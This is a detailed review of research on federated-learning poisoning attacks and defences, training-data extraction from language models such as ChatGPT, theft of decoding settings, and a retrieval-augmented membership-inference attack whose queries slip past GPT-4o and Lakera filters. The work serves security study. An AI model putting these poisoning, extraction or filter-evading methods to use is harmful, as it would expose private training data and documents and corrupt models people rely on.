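With 20% malicious clients, the averages of the benign and malicious updates must be about 5.5σ apart for Divide-and-Conquer's guarantee to hold. Attackers can stay closer than that, but doing so caused little harm when the data was evenly distributed. On the AlexNet model, the strongest attack, designed specifically to beat Divide-and-Conquer, reduced accuracy by 6.1 points, compared with 36.8 points for the best earlier rule.

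When clients' data is uneven, σ is larger and false updates no longer stand out. FEMNIST is uneven because each client has one person's handwriting. An attacker who saw all the honest updates used Min-Sum to reduce the accuracy of a FEMNIST model protected by Divide-and-Conquer from 86.6% to 7.3%. Attackers who could not see those updates reduced accuracy by at most 12.7 points. Resampling, an existing technique for evening out client updates, weakened the defence, and accuracy fell by at least 43 points in every test. Divide-and-Conquer also needs an estimate of how many clients are malicious. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes uneven data as a general problem for robust aggregation.

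### Voting on rankings

Mozaffari led work on a defence that restricts what clients can send. An ordinary update is a list of numbers that can take almost any value, so an attacker has a huge range of possible updates to search. *FRL* (Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) introduced Federated Rank Learning, in which a client can send only a ranking.

The server starts with a network whose connections have random strengths that never change. Training consists of choosing which connections to keep (half of them in the experiments). Each client ranks the connections by how useful they are on its own data. The server turns the ranks into points, adds them up and keeps the connections with the most points.

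Suppose a network has four connections, A to D, and two honest clients both rank them in that order from least to most useful. Each gives A one point, B two, C three and D four. A malicious client reverses the order. The totals are 6, 7, 8 and 9, so the server, which keeps the two highest, still keeps C and D. The malicious client can submit only one ranking, and it counts the same as any other client's.

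With 10% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, Federated Rank Learning's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, while accuracy fell to 56.3% with the trimmed mean and 58.8% with Multi-Krum. With 20% malicious clients, Federated Rank Learning reached 69.5%. The server does not need to estimate the number of attackers, and each client exchanges 26.2 megabytes with it instead of 40.2.

Reversing the whole ranking is a poor attack because it wastes effort on connections that are nowhere near the cut-off, as Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust*. In the example, the malicious client does better to concentrate on B and C. If it gives B four points, C one, A two and D three, the totals for A to D are 4, 8, 7 and 11. The server then keeps B and D and drops C, which both honest clients wanted.

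In Gong and colleagues' attack, malicious clients find the vulnerable connections from their own clean data and the previous round's ranking, without seeing any honest client's update. With 20% malicious clients, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.3% to about 24%, whereas reversing the ranking reduced it to about 73%. When Divide-and-Conquer was added as a filter, accuracy still fell to about 28%. The claim that Federated Rank Learning is robust by design therefore holds only against weaker attacks, at least when a fifth of the clients are malicious.

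### How many phones can an attacker control?

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr, and Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage of Google argued that most research on poisoning, including their own, assumed far too many malicious clients. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones.

They classified attackers by what they know, what they can change and how often they can act, and judged only two combinations realistic:

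- An attacker who corrupts the data on some devices once, before training, and never sees the model. They put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients.
- An attacker who breaks into devices, reads the model and alters updates throughout training. This requires much deeper access, so they put the limit at 0.01%.

The limits came from surveys of federated learning and expert discussions, not from measurements of real attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues supported the limits with an argument about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and take control of their software. Controlling 0.01% of Gboard's devices would take 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and hire engineers to keep up with changes to the app. A team with that much control over people's phones could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

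When only a small share of clients is compromised, most training rounds include no attacker. In the FEMNIST experiments, the server chose 50 of 34,000 clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are compromised, the server selects one in about every 200 rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice.

Their numbers only partly support that conclusion. When attackers altered the updates of 0.01% of clients, models trained with averaging lost 3.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 9 points on a set of shopping records. The paper reports the FEMNIST loss as 10 points in the introduction but about 2 in the results. Elsewhere the researchers argue that a loss of a few points matters commercially, because a company might never notice it. They also scored each model by its highest accuracy during training, so a model that an attacker destroyed late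 could still score well.

Plain averaging is also riskier at scale. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention production systems that use up to 5,000 clients per round. At that size, with 0.01% of clients compromised, about two rounds in five would include at least one attacker, and one extreme update is enough to wreck an average. They also found that altered updates did more damage under averaging when rounds were larger.

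The case for simple defences is stronger. Norm-bounding scales any update longer than a limit τ down to length τ. With a limit of 1, the false update of −1,000 from the earlier example becomes −1, and the average is about −0.17 instead of −333. Later rounds can correct an error of that size. At the shares of compromised clients the researchers considered realistic, norm-bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean all kept accuracy losses to about one point or less. In most settings, they still did so with 1% of clients compromised.

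Norm-bounding takes about as much computation as averaging, while the computation for Multi-Krum grows with the square of the number of clients in a round. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised, norm-bounding lost just under 5 points and the other two rules lost nothing. Limiting how much data each client can contribute also prevented most of the damage from corrupted data.

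The researchers argued that contracts and professional security make altered updates unlikely in federated learning among up to about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals. Corrupted data had almost no effect in this setting. The researchers did not extend their conclusions to backdoors, and they acknowledged that simple mislabelling can plant one despite state-of-the-art defences.

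### Fake clients and consistent attacks

The cost argument is based on the assumption that an attacker has to take over real devices. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, agreed that compromising a large share of genuine clients is unaffordable, but argued that an attacker can create fake clients instead. Software can imitate many Android phones on a laptop. The server sends the shared model to fake clients as it does to genuine ones, and the attacker doesn't need any genuine client's data or updates.

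Xie and colleagues also found that earlier attacks choose a new false update each round, and many of these updates cancel out. In one experiment, the push on 35% to 40% or more of the parameters reversed direction from one round to the next. Their attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random direction for every parameter at the start and never changes it. If a defence limits each push to 0.1 and nothing else moves the parameter, 1,000 rounds of pushes in the same direction add up to 100, while pushes in random directions typically add up to about 3. The attacker also checks whether the model is moving the intended way, and makes the updates smaller if the server seems to be filtering them out.

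PoisonedFL defeated eight defences, including norm-bounding, and often reduced the model to random guessing. The researchers then tried to detect clients that always push the model in the same direction, but the attacker could avoid detection by flipping a small part of the pattern each round. The 2022 study's long test used an attack that was not consistent across rounds, so PoisonedFL's consistency is a real objection to that study.

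The number of fake clients is harder to accept. Xie and colleagues' main illustration used one fake client for every five genuine ones, which would mean 200 million fake clients for an app with a billion users. Shejwalkar and colleagues had explicitly assumed that companies already block fake accounts, and wrote that a company with millions of them should fix that problem before deploying federated learning. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how well companies can tell real phones from fake ones, and neither tested this on a deployed service. A small or new service with weak checks is more exposed than Gboard.

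Other researchers have continued to find stronger attacks. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) presents one called Trapsetter, which lowers accuracy by 8 to 10% more than other leading attacks, and warns against treating existing defences as secure. Gong and colleagues' results also suggest that these defences are vulnerable, but they involve 20% malicious clients, so they do not refute a claim about 0.1% or 0.01%.

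### Use in research and in products

Later researchers built on the 2021 attacks. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (2023) cites Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's method as one of the approaches it departs from. Its attack predicts an honest model from past versions of the shared model and makes small changes to that prediction, instead of scaling a fixed harmful direction. Citations like this are evidence of influence on research but not on products.

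The group's methods have also become standard points of comparison. Gong and colleagues, for example, compared their attack with Min-Max and Min-Sum, and tested it against defences that included Divide-and-Conquer. The group's code for Federated Rank Learning is public in the SPIN-UMass repository on GitHub, so other researchers can rerun the experiments, though this doesn't show that anyone has deployed the method.

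In 2022 Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule in practical use, and cited systems from Google, Apple, IBM and the Chinese bank WeBank. No published account shows that this work has since changed a deployed system, including any product at Google or Oracle. Companies rarely describe their defences in detail, so an undisclosed change is possible.

Even if Google did adopt norm-bounding, Amherst would not deserve most of the credit. Kairouz had co-written a 2019 paper on norm-bounding as a defence against backdoors, and the 2022 study drew on Google's experience of running federated learning. The Amherst group mainly contributed its expertise in attacks. The study also gave companies a reason not to adopt Divide-and-Conquer, since it found that rules that needed less computation were sufficient.

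According to Shejwalkar's CV, he worked on "production friendly algorithms" for differentially private training during a 2022 Google internship. The CV does not mention a product that used them. *Recycling Scraps*, a related paper with Google researchers, uses versions of a model saved during training to improve the results.

Mozaffari developed FedPerm with Dave Dice and Virendra Marathe, who supervised the Oracle Labs internship. FedPerm rearranges model parameters to make federated learning both more private and harder to poison. These aims often conflict, because a server that cannot inspect individual updates has more trouble filtering out poisoned ones. They presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022. Houmansadr was not a co-author, so FedPerm is better evidence of Mozaffari's own research at Oracle than of the group's direct influence there.

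## Milad Nasr and Ali Naseh: what generative models reveal

With membership inference, an attacker learns only whether a record was in the training data. Models that generate text can leak more, because they sometimes reproduce passages of that data word for word. After leaving Amherst, Nasr worked at Google DeepMind on recovering such passages, which is called training data extraction. Naseh and Houmansadr studied what outsiders can learn about the systems built around language models.

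### Checking outputs against nine terabytes of text

An attacker who gets a convincing passage out of a language model cannot easily tell whether the model copied it from its training data or made it up. In 2021, researchers checked passages from GPT-2 by searching Google by hand and confirmed that about 600 were copied, a tiny share of the model's training data. Other studies gave models the true beginnings of training passages and found that they could complete roughly 1% of their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that this gap arose mostly because attackers could not recognise their successes, rather than because they had poor prompts.

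They began with nine open models whose training data is public. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia (a token is a word or part of a word) until it had produced a billion tokens, then searched its training data for every 50-token run in the output. To make the search fast enough, they used a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in a text alphabetically by the words that follow it. A computer can then look up a passage much like a word in a dictionary.

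The researchers deliberately made the 50-token rule strict, setting it at twice the longest run that news articles written after the training data was collected shared with that data, apart from direct quotations. Even so, between 0.16% and 1.4% of the models' output tokens belonged to copied passages. Each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences from its training data. The number of separate passages is smaller, because a copied passage of 60 tokens contains 11 such sequences.

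The developers of models such as Meta's LLaMA had released the parameters but not the training data, so the researchers substituted nine terabytes of text from four public collections. A match in this text is strong evidence of copying, but a model may also have copied training data that the collections don't include, so the resulting counts are lower bounds.

They also wanted to know how much an attacker could extract with unlimited queries. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish. If they tag 100 fish, later catch 50 and find tags on 10, they estimate that the lake holds 500. That method gives too low a figure for language models, because a model outputs some memorised passages far more often than others. The researchers instead used a Good–Turing estimator, which uses the frequencies of past finds to predict how likely the next one is to be new. Its estimates were also too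 low when there was little data. After a billion tokens, it predicted about 3.6 million memorised sequences for the open model GPT-Neo 6B, but the researchers found more than 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text.

### Extraction from ChatGPT

ChatGPT at first appeared to be the safest model. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to copied passages. OpenAI had trained the model, gpt-3.5-turbo, to act as a helpful chat assistant, which made it much less likely to continue text from the web. Nasr then found a kind of prompt that made the model stop behaving like an assistant and sometimes output memorised text.

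The team spent about $200 on queries and extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers. The researchers also searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them. Their index contained only 70, so the automatic check missed about half of the matches.

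Their estimate of the total number of sequences that could be extracted is much less certain. The Good–Turing method gave a lower bound of 1.5 million, which they considered far too low. If ChatGPT followed the same curve as GPT-Neo 6B, an attacker could extract hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the two models were similar enough to compare this way.

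When the researchers gave ChatGPT the beginnings of the 1,000 longest passages they had already extracted from it, it completed only 3.5% of them. A related OpenAI model without the chat training completed 75%. Prompting a model this way is the usual test for memorisation, and it would have missed most of what ChatGPT was known to have memorised. In *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a summary for general readers, the team warned that testing only the finished assistant can miss such weaknesses.

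The attack was specific to that model, and the team told OpenAI about it three months before publication. The conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), presents two attacks, which recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models including ChatGPT. Houmansadr is not an author of either version.

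### Counting the tries

The usual test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it produces the next 50. The model normally chooses the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding), so each passage gets a single yes or no. Commercial services usually choose tokens partly at random, and users can try more than once.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed counting those tries. Nasr was one of the nine authors. If a model produces a passage with probability *p* on each try, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The passage therefore appears at least once with probability

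1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In one of their examples, the open model Pythia 12B reproduced the first 36 tokens correctly but ranked the true next token second. Greedy decoding took the wrong token and never returned to the passage. With random sampling, the model produced the whole passage with probability 16.2%. An attacker would have about a 65% chance of seeing it within six tries and a 95% chance within 17.

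Instead of running all those tries, researchers can multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each correct token, which takes one pass through the passage. This requires access to those probabilities, which OpenAI did not publish for gpt-3.5-turbo.

Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the energy company Enron's emails, which were in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, while random sampling extracted 9.04% given enough tries. The greedy test can also exaggerate the risk. If a passage counts only when an attacker has at least an even chance of seeing it, random sampling needs more than 17 tries to match the greedy rate. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under random sampling.

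A model might also produce a passage by luck if it has enough tries. To test for this, the researchers used emails that were not in the training data. With 500,000 tries and a required probability of 90%, the model reproduced 0.3% of these emails, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. But the unseen emails came from a spam collection, so they may have been harder or easier to predict than Enron's business emails.

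Other researchers have since adopted the method. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that don't have to generate text from left to right.

### What counts as evidence of memorisation

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, made the comparison with unseen text a requirement. Three of them had worked on the 2024 paper, though Nasr was not involved this time. They pointed out that a model may complete a training passage just because it is predictable. To claim memorisation, researchers must show that the model gives the passage a higher probability than similar text it cannot have seen.

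They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the open model OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about 24% of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. This supports the 50-token rule that Nasr and colleagues used in 2023, at least for text like Wikipedia.

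To test whole books, the team compared each book in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with a more recent one by the same author. After removing quotations from older works, they used the highest probability of any passage in the recent book as the threshold for memorisation. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Because the threshold comes from a single comparison book, its error rate is unknown, unlike that of the Wikipedia test.

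Some of these memorised passages had probabilities as low as 10⁻²¹. An attacker making 1,000 queries a second would need almost seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Cooper and colleagues therefore proposed calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison and an attacker could realistically obtain it. With a limit of 100,000 tries per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualified.

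Developers measure memorisation in the reports they publish with new models, but mainly with the older greedy-decoding test. Hayes and colleagues mention two examples from 2024, the reports on Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3. Cooper and colleagues still described the test as standard in 2026, although the model reports they cited for this were also from 2024. There is no clear evidence that developers have switched to probabilistic extraction. The greedy test was in use before Nasr started working on extraction from language models, so its use in these reports is weak evidence of Nasr's influence and even weaker evidence of Houmansadr's.

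### Is memorisation the wrong problem?

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to memorisation. They distinguish five ways in which language models can harm privacy:

- A model reproduces its training data.
- A provider exposes users' conversations, through a security breach or policies that users did not really agree to.
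- An AI agent passes on a user's private documents.
- A model works out personal details, such as someone's location, from harmless-looking material.
- A model collects scattered public facts about one person.

In an example of the last kind, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a hidden comment on a web page. People often use such details to recover passwords.

Mireshghallah and Li examined 1,322 papers on AI privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% concerned either memorisation or cryptographic protection for conversations. Less than 8% concerned the last three problems on the list. The 92% figure combines two subjects, so it does not measure how much research concerns memorisation alone. A count of papers also cannot establish how much attention each problem deserves.

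The 2023 ChatGPT study partly supports their objection. Its method could confirm that a passage had leaked only by finding it in public text, so everything in the confirmed leaks was already available elsewhere. That limits the harm, but a person may still not want an old phone number to resurface, and an author may object to having a book copied.

Memorisation matters more when companies train on private data, and Mireshghallah and Li themselves report that the major providers now train on many consumers' conversations unless the users opt out. In tests from August and September 2025, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found that extraction of copyrighted text remained a risk in commercial models despite safeguards, although GPT-4.1 needed many more attempts and eventually refused to continue. These are good reasons to keep studying memorisation, but they don't answer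 the complaint that researchers neglect other problems.

### Inferring a model's decoding settings

Naseh's first major paper with Houmansadr, *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023), was about trade secrets rather than personal data. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a separate decoding algorithm picks one. The algorithm's settings affect how repetitive or surprising the text is. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, top-k sampling allows only the *k* most likely, and nucleus sampling allows the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen limit. Companies may pay people to compare the text that different settings produce. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues estimated that comparing nine combinations could cost $63,000.

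Their attack sends the same prompt many times. If the output never changes, the service probably uses a method without randomness. Otherwise, the attacker counts how often each next token appears and compares the counts with the model's own probabilities. The temperature τ is

τ = ln(*p*₁ / *p*₂) / ln(*q*₁ / *q*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the model's probabilities for two tokens and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their observed frequencies. Suppose the model considers one token four times as likely as another, but it appears 16 times as often. The temperature is then ln(4)/ln(16), or 0.5. Top-k and nucleus sampling do not disturb this calculation, because they scale up the frequencies of all the remaining tokens by the same factor.

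The attacker can calculate the nucleus limit from that scaling. If the temperature is 1 and a token with a probability of 40% appears 50% of the time, the allowed tokens must have a combined probability of 0.4/0.5, or 80%. For top-k sampling, the attacker counts how many different tokens appear. If the number is the same for several prompts, it is probably *k*.

The researchers simulated 100 services with randomly chosen settings, and the attack identified the right combination of methods every time. Its numerical estimates were also close, such as about 0.86 for a temperature of 0.85. Even the most complicated case, with about 400,000 short queries, would have cost between $0.80 and $40, depending on the version of GPT-3.

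The researchers chose the settings for these experiments themselves rather than using a real company's. The attacker also needs the model's probabilities for at least the two most likely tokens. Some services published these probabilities, and an attacker could estimate them if a company had built its product on a known model without retraining it. According to Naseh's own list, *Selected Publications*, the paper won a distinguished paper award at the 2023 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security.

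### Questions that only one document answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers with the help of documents fetched from a database, so a company can keep private documents out of the model's training data. The model can still reveal what it memorised in training. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) used probabilistic extraction on 50,000 web passages in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* and found that adding a retrieved document reduced the total leakage. But many passages remained extractable, and a few became extractable only after the document was added.

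The database that a retrieval-augmented generation system searches can also leak information. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adapted membership inference to find out whether a database contains a particular document, which the attacker already has a copy of. If the document is a medical record, for example, its presence in the database may reveal that someone is a patient.

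Earlier attacks made unusual requests that security filters can look for. One asked the system whether a text was in its context. Another, S²MIA, submitted half of a document and measured how closely the response resembled the original. A third, MBA, removed words from the document and asked the system to fill them in.

Naseh and colleagues instead had GPT-4o write a one-sentence description of the document and 30 yes-or-no questions about it. Each query combines the description, which helps the system find the document, with one of the questions. For a paper about a sensor for spherical robots, one question was whether such robots typically have a sealed outer shell. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the document and supplies the correct answers. The attacker then calculates

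score = (correct answers − λ × "I don't know" answers) / number of questions

where λ sets the penalty for not knowing. If λ is 0.5, a system with 27 correct answers and one "I don't know" scores 0.88. One with 15 correct answers and ten "I don't know"s scores 0.33, which suggests that the document is missing.

The team tested the attack on three collections of scientific and medical documents, with four language models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often two filters, GPT-4o (which the researchers told to look for such attacks) and Lakera (a commercial product), caught each attack's queries. The last two columns show the share of documents in the database that each attack identified at a 1% false-positive rate, for medical documents with Phi-4 and scientific papers with Llama 3.1. The direct question produces only a yes or no, so it has no comparable figure.

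| Attack | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by Lakera | Identified, Phi-4 | Identified, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 16.0% | – | – |
| S²MIA | 62.6% | 7.0% | 20.8% | 20.7% |
| MBA | 92.8% | 97.4% | 26.5% | 79.8% |
| Naseh and colleagues | 1.2% | 5.0% | 89.7% | 67.2% |

At that false-positive rate, the new attack identified more documents than competing attacks in ten of the twelve combinations of model and collection. MBA did better in the other two, both with Llama 3.1, which can answer many of the questions without any document. That comparison assumes MBA's queries are not blocked, although either filter would have stopped nearly all of them. Lakera flagged 12.6% of genuine questions to a medical chatbot, a higher share than it flagged of the new attack's queries, so a stricter filter would probably block many ordinary users.

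The attack costs about $0.017 per document. It works poorly on very short or generic texts, and similar documents in the database can cause false alarms. A company could defend itself by making the system answer less accurately, but that would defeat the purpose of the database.

The detection rates may be too favourable to the attacker because the filters judged each query separately. All 30 queries about a document begin with the same description, so a company that looked at a user's whole history might notice them. The attacker could reword the description or use several accounts, but the experiments did not test either tactic.

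### Image models and censorship

Naseh and Houmansadr also wrote papers on image generators that memorise training pictures and on ways to plant hidden biases in these generators. Naseh also worked on attacks that slow down reasoning models. In 2025 Naseh, Houmansadr and four others released *R1dacted*, a preprint about censorship in R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It connects the group's original subject, internet censorship, with its newer work on AI.
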